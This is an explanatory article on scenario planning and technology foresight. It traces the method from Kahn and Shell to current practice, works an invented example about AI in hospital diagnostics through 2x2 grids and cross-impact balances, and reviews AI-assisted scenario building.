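# Scenario planning for technology foresight: plausibility, probability and trust

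## What scenario planning is and where it came from

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future by describing several ways it could unfold and asking what one would do in each. Armed forces, governments and companies have used it since the 1950s, mostly for decisions with long-lasting consequences, such as which weapons to develop or where to build a refinery. People turn to it when they doubt that any single prediction is good enough to plan on.

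A *scenario* is a description of one way the future could unfold, with the causes that lead there. A parcel company deciding whether to invest in delivery drones might write one in which regulators let drones fly beyond their operators' sight, supermarkets put launch pads on their roofs, drone delivery becomes cheaper than van delivery, and by 2032 vans carry only heavy goods in most suburbs. A *scenario set* is a few contrasting scenarios used together. The company might add a second scenario, in which a drone falls on a playground in 2028 and the government bans flights over towns, and a third, in which pavement robots turn out cheaper and drones serve only islands and farms.

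A *forecast* states what will happen, or how likely something is, in a way that someone can later score. "There is a 20% chance that drones will carry more than one British parcel in twenty in 2032" is a forecast. Someone can count the parcels when the year ends, and after enough forecasts they can work out how good the forecaster is. Nobody can score the playground story this way, because its author never said it would happen.

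The literature is less consistent than these definitions suggest. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) quotes a complaint from 1991 that few techniques in futures studies have caused so much confusion, and lists later scholars who made the same complaint. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) borrowed the phrase "methodological chaos" to describe the many scenario techniques. Part of the confusion is that some writers use "scenario" to mean a sequence of events and others use it to mean an end state. The American strategist Herman Kahn, who did more than anyone to bring the word into planning, used it in the first sense. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) described a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Four decades later, the European Environment Agency's *Looking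 back on looking forward* (2009), a review written by RAND researchers, defined a scenario as a consistent and plausible picture of a possible future reality, which is closer to an end state. A scenario should include the causes that lead to its end state, because someone who sees only the end state can't judge how the world would get there or notice when it has started to move that way.

### Possible, plausible, probable and preferable

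This field mainly uses four adjectives to describe futures. A future is *possible* if nothing we know rules it out. Drones could carry every parcel in Britain by 2032, for example, because no law of physics forbids it. A future is *plausible* if it is credible enough, given present knowledge, to be worth preparing for, and most people would consider the drone ban plausible. It is *probable* to some degree, with a stated or implied likelihood between 0 and 1. It is *preferable* if somebody wants it. Only this last term depends on whose wishes we consider, and the parcel company and the people under the flight path will prefer different futures.

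The meaning of "plausible" is disputed. Kahn applied the word to the events leading to a future, whereas the European Environment Agency's reviewers applied it to the future itself. Some readers take it to mean "fairly likely", others "coherent", and others only "not absurd". Practitioners also disagree about how to test for plausibility and whether a scenario should carry a likelihood.

### Kahn in America, Berger in France

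Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US Air Force, at a time when its analysts were proud of their computers. In a 1950s survey of the analysts' methods, he and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished two kinds of uncertainty, and the distinction still explains why people use scenarios. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a history based on archives and interviews, describes both kinds. "Statistical uncertainty" concerns random fluctuations, and mathematics handles it well. "Real uncertainty" comes from differing assumptions and objectives, and calculating probabilities cannot remove it. Kahn and Mann's example of real uncertainty was how people value different categories of human life (civilian or military, friendly, neutral or enemy).

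Kahn wrote stories to deal with the second kind of uncertainty. Each had to show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. At first, most of the situations were wars. In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute, which began selling the approach to companies in 1964 for between $5,000 and $25,000. IBM and Lockheed were among the first year's customers.

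The French tradition began with a different concern, the need to look further ahead as the world changes faster. Gaston Berger, a philosopher and industrialist, revived the word *prospective* for the study of the future in a 1957 article, according to Futuribles, the French foresight organisation that grew out of the same movement. IWEPS's *Qu’entend-on par « attitude prospective » ?*, a guide from a public institute in Wallonia, includes his comparison of the modern world to a car driving ever faster at night on an unknown road, which needs headlights that reach further and further ahead. Novia Salcedo's *Gaston Berger 50 years ago* (2008) quotes his remark that the future is not only what can happen or what is most likely, but increasingly "what we would have wanted it to be". The remark covers possible, probable and preferable futures, but not plausible ones.

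This difference in emphasis lasted. Godet (2010), the best-known of Berger's successors, still described *prospective* as mastering the change one expects and bringing about the change one desires. The usual histories name a third school, also from RAND, which adjusts statistical trends for the probabilities of events that might disrupt them. These histories are probably incomplete, since MacKay and McKiernan (2018), in *Scenario Thinking*, found early British work on public policy in the archives that many accounts had overlooked. The version most organisations now use is *intuitive logics*, which came from Kahn by way of an oil company. In this method, a group builds stories by discussing a few uncertain factors that matter greatly to the decision.

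### What Shell's planners did before 1973

From 1965, Royal Dutch/Shell used a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and largely assumed that existing trends would continue. But longer-term studies suggested that oil would switch from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, with jumps in the price. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), which draws on the scenario archives in Oxford, dates Shell's first scenario exercise to 1967. Ted Newland, a Shell executive, and Pierre Wack, an economist from its French company, had both encountered Kahn's ideas first-hand.

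Most of what people know about the few years that followed comes from Wack (1985), *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article that is more open about early failures than its reputation suggests. The first attempt, in France, combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the state would open up its oil market, into four futures. These led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. In 1971 the planners gave top management four internally consistent global scenarios covering a wide range, but management could not use them. Wack concluded that the planners had presented raw uncertainty without separating what was open from what was already settled. He called the settled part "predetermined elements" and compared it to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, a flood will reach the towns downstream within days.

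The planners went through the oil-producing countries one at a time, asking how much oil each had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of useful ways to spend the revenue. Those that could pump much more had little reason to, because inflation would erode money in the bank but not the value of oil left in the ground. Meanwhile, demand for oil was climbing fast.

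In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed that supply would be disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation, and explored what would happen if private enterprise responded, if governments did, or if nobody did, which meant an energy crisis. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil. Wack did not believe this, but included the B family to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One B scenario, "three miracles", required extraordinary luck in exploration, producer countries happy to run down their reserves for the customer's benefit, and no war or accident at a time with no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province. Even with only three provinces, the chance of success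 in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%, if the results were independent.

This got top management's attention, and they agreed to extend scenario planning through the company and to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. Yet within months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. Shell's planners made the 1973 scenarios blunter. They treated the disruption as certain and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water round the bend. They also kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The embargo came in October 1973, and oil prices quadrupled.

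### How much the Shell story proves

In the popular account, Shell saw the crisis coming while its rivals did not. In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, went through Wack's papers and the British government's files and found that the planners did describe a crisis beforehand, warn ministers and influence the company. But Turnbull also found that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages. Shell's date for the crisis was wrong by about two years. By Wack's own account, the events of October won over any managers who still had doubts, so it is hard to say how much the scenarios had done by themselves.

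By 1973 Wack's team had discarded the B family of scenarios and was telling managers that prices would rise whatever happened. This was very nearly a forecast, and a good one, right about the direction though vague about the date. Its success is odd evidence for a method promoted as doing without forecasts. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, both former Shell planners, wrote in the Harvard Business Review (2013) that scenario planning at Shell had "never really been about predicting the future". They may be right, but the method's fame rests on a prediction that came true.

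Several of the people who have told the story of Shell's scenarios worked with the company. Wack ran the team, and Wilkinson and Kupers worked there later. Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) draws on fifty years of personal experience with Shell and other organisations. Andersson notes that economic historians on Shell's payroll wrote the official corporate history, and describes a "mythologization" that followed Wack's articles. Fosbrook traces how business journalists came to portray Wack as a seer, and calls a direct connection between the scenarios and better strategy or profits at Shell "questionable". Fosbrook also reports that Jefferson, Wilkinson and Kupers all regard it as an urban legend that scenarios let Shell anticipate the oil shocks of the 1970s. The documents that might settle how managers used the scenarios are in company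 archives with restricted access.

Turnbull and Fosbrook disagree about the scenarios' influence at Shell, and Turnbull, who can cite Wack's papers, is probably right. Evidence of influence does not show that the scenarios benefited the company, though. Showing that would require knowing what Shell would have done without them, or how similar companies fared with and without scenarios, and one company's history cannot supply either. The 1973 scenario is remembered because it resembled what happened. Art Kleiner, the journalist who did most to spread the admiring account of Shell's scenarios, conceded in strategy+business that Shell went on to make some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s that its scenarios might have helped it avoid.

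### Makers, deciders and outside readers

Three groups want different things from a set of scenarios. Those who make the scenarios want people to take them seriously, and would rather not look foolish afterwards. Wack admitted that his team had at first tried to write scenarios it "would not be ashamed of" when it later compared them with events. Those who use the scenarios to make decisions want help with the choice they face, and are often already attached to a plan. Outside readers, such as investors, voters or another government, did not take part in making the scenarios, so they need to know what the makers assumed and left out.

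Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject, describe two recent cases where these interests collided. At NASA's Johnson Space Center a new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three futures, one of which had the centre linking NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a 2006 retreat they rejected the set and wrote their own, in which the centre's old dominance continued. The partnership idea took hold later anyway. (The lead author of that study spent more than three decades inside NASA, so this too is one case told by a participant.)

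In the second case, Wade and colleagues read the public climate reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail on how they had built their scenarios or how the results affected their strategy. Their temperature projections and data sources also varied so much that investors could hardly compare one firm with another. This left room for companies to choose scenarios that made them look good.

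What people use scenarios for depends on which of these parties they have in mind. There are four main uses:

- *Widening attention*: getting people to consider developments they would otherwise dismiss, as the NASA team did with commercial spaceflight.
- *Testing plans*: asking how an existing strategy would fare in each future. Shell had its refining and marketing companies check their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with one of the B scenarios as a cross-check.
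- *Starting discussion*: giving people who see the world differently something common to argue about. Wack recalled that the 1972 meetings ran unusually long, and that companies from Finland to New Zealand came to know what "the rapids" meant.
- *Persuading*: moving an audience towards a conclusion the makers have already reached.

Shell's scenarios also seem to have been meant to persuade, which fits awkwardly with their other purposes. According to Turnbull, Shell took its crisis scenario to governments partly to encourage energy saving, because customers who needed less oil would have less reason to nationalise it. Andersson argues that the scenarios served to convince managers, Western governments and the public that the multinational oil company had a lasting role. These motives don't make the analysis wrong, but they do change how an outsider should read the scenarios. Wack designed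 the B family of scenarios to prove untenable, and Shell's managers could question the planners until they understood why. Someone who had only the written scenarios might have assumed that the planners thought all six futures equally worth preparing for.

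## Framing the question and building a set of scenarios

In intuitive logics, managers usually help write the scenarios, so they don't have to question the planners afterwards as Shell's managers did. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the standard process into eight stages in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*. Other manuals divide it differently but keep nearly the same order. A group starts from a decision, collects the forces that could affect it, picks two uncertain ones and writes four stories.

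In an invented example, a health ministry must decide in 2027 how to run its diagnostic services until 2032. These services take and read X-rays, CT scans and tissue samples. The ministry has too few specialists to read them all, and it doesn't know how much of this work AI will be able to take over or who will sell the software.

### The decision, its owner and the horizon

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), starts with a "scoping question" that everyone involved agrees on. GO-Science warns that a team asking only about the future of the car is likely to miss changes in how else people get around. But a very wide question produces answers that have little bearing on the organisation's decisions. If the ministry asked about the future of health care, it would learn little about scanners, and if it asked which software to buy, it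 would overlook the possibility that it should train more doctors instead. The ministry settles on "How should we staff and equip diagnostic services until 2032?"

A scenario exercise needs someone who owns the decision, in this case the director of diagnostic services, who holds the training budget and signs the contracts. In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, the former Shell planner Kees van der Heijden argues that planners must tailor scenarios to one client and involve that client directly, because other people's scenarios are mostly dull and only relevant by luck. He recommends first interviewing the client's team and letting them lead the conversation towards whatever puzzles or worries them. Interviewers often begin by asking team members which three questions they would put to an oracle. The director might ask whether AI will read scans without supervision, what it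 will cost, and whether young doctors will still want to become radiologists.

In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) describe what can happen when the owners are not involved. Planners at an American city's water utility wrote scenarios of supply and demand, but most operational managers had no idea what to do with them. When another exercise was suggested ten years later, few people were interested. Schoemaker and Phadnis think Shell's first scenarios failed for the same reason, because a small central group wrote them without enough top leaders. Wack blamed the content, and both explanations could be right. Owners who take part can also do damage, as NASA's leaders did when they threw out the future they disliked. The director should therefore choose the question and let other people propose the futures.

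The horizon is the year in which the stories end. GO-Science recommends at least five years and generally ten to twenty or more, while Schoemaker and Phadnis say that it should typically run past the organisation's current planning horizon. The ministry's budget plan ends in 2029, and scanners it buys in 2027 will still be running in 2032, so 2032 is far enough ahead to matter to the decision, though short by GO-Science's standard. The argument for stopping there is that AI changes so quickly that a story about hospitals in 2045 would be mostly guesswork. But hospitals change slowly, and a group looking only five years ahead may simply describe today's hospitals with newer machines. If every story only extends current trends, the horizon is too near.

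### Collecting and sorting the driving forces

A *driving force*, or driver, is something outside the organisation's control that could change the answer to its question. GO-Science suggests looking for drivers under six headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental) and writing each one so that the direction of change is clear. For example, "Sustained economic growth in China" is better than "The Economy".

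The organisation's own choices don't belong on the list. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* separates the OECD from the players it deals with and from the wider world, to test how it would act in a world it hadn't chosen. The director can decide whether the ministry trains 500 more radiologists, so the scenarios must leave that open.

The group then places each driver on a chart by importance and uncertainty. The ministry's sorting might go like this:

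- *Important and fairly certain*: the population is ageing, so demand for scans will rise. The number of radiologists is also nearly fixed, since their training takes about a decade from the start of medical school, and almost everyone who will qualify by 2032 has already begun. Wack would have called these predetermined elements, and they belong in all four stories.
- *Important and uncertain*: how soon AI can read scans without a specialist checking, how many companies sell such systems, whether regulators allow unsupervised reading, who pays when a system misses a tumour, whether hospitals may pool patients' images, and whether patients accept a machine's verdict. These are the critical uncertainties.
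- *Unimportant but uncertain*: which file format hospitals will use for archived images. The ministry can keep an eye on it.
- *Unimportant and certain*: the last film X-rays will disappear. The ministry can ignore this.

People will disagree about where drivers belong on the chart, and the disagreements are often more useful than the chart itself. Voting settles them quickly but favours whatever most people already worry about, while arguing takes longer and favours the confident. GO-Science raises a more basic problem, that participants may not have come across a wide enough range of drivers, and suggests bringing in outside experts or a ready-made list. If every item already appears in the ministry's last strategy document, the group needs more outsiders. Van der Heijden describes the opposite failure, in which scenarios too far from what an organisation already half knows come across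 as science fiction, "fun maybe, but useless for business decisions".

### Choosing two axes

GO-Science advises taking at least ten critical uncertainties into the next workshop and turning each into a line between two opposite outcomes. The group sorts the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and picks the most important line from each. In the worksheet that accompanies the toolkit, everyone votes for one line in each category. The group then crosses the two chosen lines to make a two-by-two grid, and each quadrant becomes a scenario.

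The 2x2 grid is probably popular because its four stories are easy to remember and tell apart. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* notes that researchers have called it the "standard" approach, but finds that planners within the same tradition interpret it very differently and that it is harder to use well than it looks.

The first is choosing axes that are correlated. Suppose the ministry crossed "AI progress fast or slow" with "regulators allow or forbid unsupervised reading". Regulators are much more likely to allow it if the systems are good, so it would be hard to write plausible scenarios for two of the four corners. The group would notice this when it tried to explain why regulators had approved systems that didn't work. A useful test is to imagine learning how one uncertainty turned out and ask whether that would change your view of the other.

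Another common result is a grid with one plainly good corner. The United Nations Development Programme's sample grid crosses fast or slow adoption of technology with high or low social cohesion, so one corner is a thriving, inclusive digital society and the opposite corner is a divided, "innovation-starved" world. A group with a grid like this tends to discuss how to reach the good corner instead of preparing for the others. The remedy is to choose axes with drawbacks at both ends. Failing that, GO-Science suggests asking for the downside of any future that sounds too pleasant and the upside of any that sounds too grim.

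The four scenarios can also end up too close to the present. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide from a network of artists and researchers, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of today. The ministry would have this problem if a radiologist checked every scan in all four of its stories and only the amount of software varied slightly. GO-Science's worksheet has the facilitator ask which corner feels most comfortable and which most challenging. If nobody finds any of them challenging, the group should go back to its list.

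The ministry chooses "AI progress fast or slow" and "many suppliers or few". It defines the ends of each so that people don't later use the same words to mean different things. "Fast" means that by 2032 AI reads most routine scans alone, as accurately as a specialist. "Slow" means that a specialist still has to check every report, which could happen even if AI improves quickly at other work. "Many" means that at least six companies sell approved systems and a hospital can switch between them within a year. "Few" means that only one or two companies sell them.

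These axes aren't perfectly independent. If the best systems are very expensive to train, fast progress will favour a few rich companies. But if developers give capable models away, fast progress will let many small companies compete. Since fast progress could have either effect, each corner has a believable story, and the axes are independent enough for this purpose.

| | Many suppliers | Few suppliers |
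|---|---|---|
| **AI progress fast** | Motorway | Toll Road |
| **AI progress slow** | Country Lanes | Single Track |

GO-Science recommends scenario names that share a theme and don't give away which future the authors prefer. The ministry's director wanted to call Toll Road "Monopoly", but the group talked her out of it.

- *Motorway.* In 2028 developers release free models that read scans nearly as well as specialists, and dozens of small companies build approved products on them. Prices fall every year, and by 2031 most patients get the results of a routine scan the same day. The products disagree on borderline cases, though, and new versions appear faster than regulators can test them.
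- *Toll Road.* Reading scans unsupervised turns out to require enormous collections of patients' images, which only two companies can afford to assemble. Their systems are excellent, and by 2031 hospitals that use them have almost no waiting lists. When the first contracts come up for renewal both companies raise their prices by half, and a new rival would need three years to win approval.
- *Country Lanes.* AI gets better at single tasks, such as finding a broken wrist, but it keeps missing rare diseases, so specialists still check every report. Each task needs only a modest system, and many small companies, some of them founded by hospital doctors, sell a tool for one or two tasks. The tools are cheap and save some time, but a typical hospital runs fifteen of them and they don't work together.
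- *Single Track.* In 2028 a widely used system misses several hundred cancers, and regulators start to demand trials so long that most small companies leave the market. Two scanner manufacturers remain, and they build cautious AI tools into their own machines and update them every few years. Staff trust the tools, but specialists still read every scan, and a hospital that buys a scanner is stuck with its software for a decade.

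Each of these futures has benefits and drawbacks for the ministry. Motorway is cheap but hard to supervise, and Single Track is safe but leaves the shortage of specialists in place.

### Writing the stories and showing them to outsiders

The worksheet gives each group fifteen minutes on each of the four corners. That is enough time to collect ideas about what life would be like there, but not to work out how the world got there. Most of that work happens afterwards, when somebody writes up the stories. The writer can start from the present and move forward a year at a time, or start from 2032 and ask what must have happened the year before. Working forwards makes it harder to skip a step but easier to drift back to business as usual. Working backwards guarantees that the story reaches its corner, but sometimes only through an implausible event.

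Van der Heijden advises writers working in either direction to explain why a likely conflict in their story never breaks out. The ministry's first draft of Toll Road did not do this. In it, two companies raised their prices by half and everyone paid. A hospital buyer who read the draft asked why no third company had come in to undercut them. The group had no answer, so it looked up how long approval takes and added the three-year wait to the story.

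Outsiders are useful mainly because they know about areas where the organisation's own knowledge is patchy. Van der Heijden, following Wack, describes bringing in such "remarkable people", who don't normally take part in the organisation's discussions. If the ministry invites them early, while it is listing drivers, they can change which axes it picks. If it invites them after the first draft, they have something concrete to criticise, but by then the group has become attached to its grid. Inviting some at each stage would take only a few more days. Outsiders who suggest only small wording changes are probably too much like the people who wrote the stories.

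The method depends heavily on judgement, and Wright, Cairns and colleagues, in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, report that some academics have called it an "art" without theoretical or methodological rigour. The criticism is fair, because a second team at the ministry could start from the same list of drivers, pick patients' trust and legal liability as its axes, and write four quite different stories without either team being wrong. The ministry can at least keep the full list and its reasons for dropping the other drivers, so that a later reader can see what the grid leaves out.

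### How the Centre for Future Generations arrived at five scenarios

The grid keeps two uncertainties and reduces the rest to details. The legal and political questions on the ministry's list appear only as events in particular scenarios, which may leave out too much in a subject with many such questions. *The future of AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, places its five scenarios on two variables very similar to the ministry's. The first is whether progress is fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. The second is whether a single dominant actor develops advanced AI or several compete.

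In *Plateau*, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In *Big AI*, a few companies sell capable agents and consolidate their control of the market. The remaining three scenarios, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*, involve faster progress. The authors assume that the computing power used in the largest training runs initially grows 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau*, 3-fold in *Big AI*, 3.25-fold in *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race*, and 3.5-fold in *Take-off*.

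Three fast scenarios don't fit into the two fast corners of a grid. The Centre for Future Generations didn't start from a grid, though, and chose its method because it could handle more than two dimensions. Between August 2024 and April 2025 the team did roughly the following:

1. It listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped some factors as causes of the others (a public backlash, a global recession) and some as consequences (job losses, rapid uptake).
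2. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. "Clear front-runner", for instance, means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
3. It considered every combination of answers. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512.
4. It discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten main narratives.
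5. It drafted the narratives year by year, showed them to 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and revised them.

The stage between 512 combinations and ten narratives is where most of the judgement went in. The Centre describes four kinds of combination that it excluded:

- no automated AI research and no reliable way to align very capable AI with its developers' goals, because alignment matters less if AI never becomes that capable;
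- an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, which the team thought unrealistic;
- a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement, which it thought contradictory;
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, without large-scale misuse.

Applied strictly, these exclusions would still leave 210 combinations. The first two involve the same three questions and leave five of their eight combinations, the third leaves seven of eight, the fourth leaves three of four, and the ninth question stays free, which gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2. The team reduced these to ten by merging combinations when changing one answer wouldn't change what a policymaker should think about the story, though another team could easily have merged them differently.

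Many of the ten narratives began the same way, so the team combined them into a published set of five openings with two endings each. *Arms Race*, for example, follows *Diplomacy* until 2027. Stories that share an opening split where a distinctive event sends them in different directions. The team did not aim for five openings, though it did expect that readers could handle only about ten stories. Speed and concentration help readers navigate the set, but they don't distinguish a world where governments race from one where they negotiate, a difference that matters enormously to policymakers.

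Outside experts changed this set of scenarios more than they changed the ministry's. The team had assumed that a state-backed race would lead to open conflict. The experts suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, and the published *Arms Race* includes both endings. The experts had no direct ties to industry, which kept out commercial interests but also excluded many of the people building the systems.

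The fourth exclusion matters most to the ministry. The Centre said that a world with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse was not unlikely, but left it out because it thought misuse more relevant to policy. Motorway comes close to that world. The Centre also left out detailed changes in particular sectors, and one ending of *Plateau* has a single sentence on diagnosis, about doctors learning to cross-check AI recommendations. The set was never meant for a director of diagnostic services. Van der Heijden's warning about borrowed scenarios applies here even though the set is careful and well documented.

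### A shorter process with AI's help

Building a set of scenarios can take eight months, which is a long time for an organisation with a contract to sign. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, describe how two companies did it in about two months, mainly by asking a smaller question. The planners start from the *ghost scenario*, the unwritten future that an organisation's current strategy takes for granted, instead of surveying everything that might change. They find the three to five assumptions in it that leaders most want to examine, and build scenarios in which those assumptions fail. The approach builds on *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, in which Lang and Ramírez (2024) argue that business leaders tend to work with a single implicit view of the future.

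Fazer, a Finnish maker of chocolate, bread and plant-based drinks, first asked what would happen if its sales volume or margins collapsed. The planners found that these questions focused too much on the company itself to broaden anyone's thinking. They then interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the business held, many of them about the supply of raw materials. In March 2024, 20 senior people from across the company spent two days working on eight of the assumptions. A month later the team had half a dozen scenarios and dropped a few that were too similar or irrelevant. In one scenario it kept, climate change badly damages the crops that Fazer depends on and the countermeasures fall short. Until then the company had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of reducing its own emissions.

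Unum, a British insurer that sells sickness and life cover through employers, began its scenario project in January 2025 and needed the scenarios by mid-March. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting jobs. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely, and mapped a chain of events leading to 2040. The strategy ran only to 2030, but the scenarios extended to 2040 to help people think more freely. The final set contained the ghost scenario, which was the future executives already expected, and three alternatives. The scenarios differed in how AI affected jobs and how far the government intervened.

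Language models helped with the research, drafted the narratives and, at Unum, turned them into three-minute videos. To check the results, Unum's team went back to the original documents that the model had pointed to, and Fazer had outside experts review its descriptions. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. These figures cover only part of the job and rely on the researchers' own guess at how long the work would have taken by hand. The researchers add that without AI there would have been no videos at all. Their comparison with processes that take six months or more also overstates the shorter method's advantage, since GO-Science thinks an ordinary team can write four scenarios and test a policy against them in several weeks. Two of the four authors work for the companies concerned, and nobody built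 a set of scenarios by a slower method for either company to compare.

First, the shorter process gives up breadth. Interviews with managers bring out assumptions they can recognise when asked. They are less likely to raise the possibility of a war over Taiwan, which the Centre included in its list of 25 because it would cut off the supply of AI chips. The ministry's ghost scenario would probably include a specialist checking every scan in 2032, and challenging that assumption would lead directly to Motorway and Toll Road. The ghost scenario might not cover who sells the software, because nobody at the ministry has considered the question.

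When a model writes the scenarios, participants also lose the thinking that comes from writing them. The OECD's authors went much further than Fazer or Unum. They described their situation to a model in a handful of prompts and had it produce four scenarios in minutes, skipping the usual weeks of scanning for signs of change. They compared the results to microwaved food, good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues but not for official publication without thorough review. They also thought that scenarios written by people remain particularly valuable when the process of making them gets participants to think. Better models can probably make up for the missing research. But if a model had written Toll Road, complete with its three-year wait for approval, the ministry's group would not have discovered that it had no answer to the hospital buyer's question.

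## Other ways to construct scenarios

The ministry listed six critical uncertainties but used only two in its grid. If each of the six could turn out in three ways, there would be 3⁶, or 729, combinations, and the ministry wrote stories about four. It may have picked good ones, but it never looked at the rest. Other methods either search the combinations systematically or don't try to cover them and focus on something else.

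### Scoring how uncertainties affect one another

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed *cross-impact balances* in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) argues that people can't work through many factors by discussion alone. Ten factors can affect one another in 90 ways, and about half of those usually matter. Psychologists have found that people can keep track of about seven things at once, perhaps fewer.

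The method works like this:

1. The group picks its factors, typically 10 to 20, and writes down two to four possible states for each.
2. For every pair of factors, in both directions, it scores how strongly each state of one favours or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours).
3. It takes one combination, with one state for each factor. For each factor in turn, it adds up the scores that the possible states receive from the chosen states of all the other factors.
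4. It keeps the combination if every chosen state has the highest total for its factor. A tie for first place counts.
5. It repeats this for every combination, or lets software do it.

A combination fails when the rest of the scenario pushes some factor towards a different state from the one in the story.

The ministry can work through a small case by hand. It keeps its two axes and adds a third factor, whether hospitals may pool patients' images. Three factors with two states each give eight combinations. The table below shows the group's scores for "fast", "many" and "allowed". Switching either state in a pair to its opposite reverses the sign of the score, so a ban on pooling scores −2 for fast progress and +2 for slow.

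| If this is the case | Fast progress | Many suppliers | Pooling allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | – | 0 | +1 |
| Progress is slow | – | +1 | −1 |
| Suppliers are many | 0 | – | 0 |
| Suppliers are few | +1 | – | −2 |
| Pooling is allowed | +2 | +2 | – |
| Pooling is forbidden | −2 | −1 | – |

The group has a reason for each score. Shared images help newcomers train their systems, so pooling makes a market with many suppliers more likely. Rich companies can spend more on research, so having few suppliers helps progress a little. But voters would dislike handing their scans to one or two companies, so having few suppliers makes pooling much less likely.

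Now take Toll Road, where progress is fast and suppliers are few, and assume that pooling is forbidden. Fast progress gets +1 from the few suppliers and −2 from the ban, a total of −1. Slow progress therefore has +1 and wins, and the combination fails. The same sums for all eight combinations give these totals, where a positive number favours "fast", "many" or "allowed" and a negative number favours the opposite:

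| Combination | Progress | Suppliers | Pooling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, many, allowed | +2 | +2 | +1 | Keep (Motorway) |
| Fast, many, forbidden | −2 | −1 | +1 | Discard |
| Fast, few, allowed | +3 | +2 | −1 | Discard |
| Fast, few, forbidden | −1 | −1 | −1 | Discard (Toll Road) |
| Slow, many, allowed | +2 | +3 | −1 | Discard |
| Slow, many, forbidden | −2 | 0 | −1 | Keep (Country Lanes) |
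| Slow, few, allowed | +3 | +3 | −3 | Discard |
| Slow, few, forbidden | −1 | 0 | −3 | Keep (Single Track) |

Toll Road is the only one of the ministry's four stories that doesn't survive, because the group thought a ban on pooling would slow AI down more than two rich companies could speed it up. In the story, though, the two companies assemble their own collections of images. If the group believes that, it should raise the score for the effect of few suppliers on fast progress from +1 to +2. The total for Toll Road's progress then becomes 0, a tie, and all four stories survive.

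So a one-point difference on a seven-point scale determines whether Toll Road is in the set. This is useful if the ministry treats the result as a question to investigate, though it would be alarming if the ministry took it as a finding about the world. The director now knows that Toll Road depends on whether companies can get enough images without the hospitals, which someone can find out.

Larger cases show effects that are hard to see by eye. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) gives an example in which five acquaintances each agree with a statement, disagree with it or don't care. Only 2 of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion in both. Neither influences the other directly, but they are connected through other people in the group.

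Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, went through 13 reports on the method. The few case studies that compared it with intuitive logics seemed to confirm that it regularly finds futures that discussion groups overlook. It also leaves a record of why each combination stayed or went. (Weimer-Jehle has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the review gives as much room to the drawbacks.)

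The main drawback is the time it takes. Scoring all six of the ministry's uncertainties, with three states each, would take 270 separate judgements, or four and a half hours at a minute each without any discussion. The method also scores only pairs, so it cannot easily represent cases where a third factor changes how two others interact. The arithmetic can make the scores look more objective than they are, since a group's agreed score may only be a majority vote or the opinion of its most senior member.

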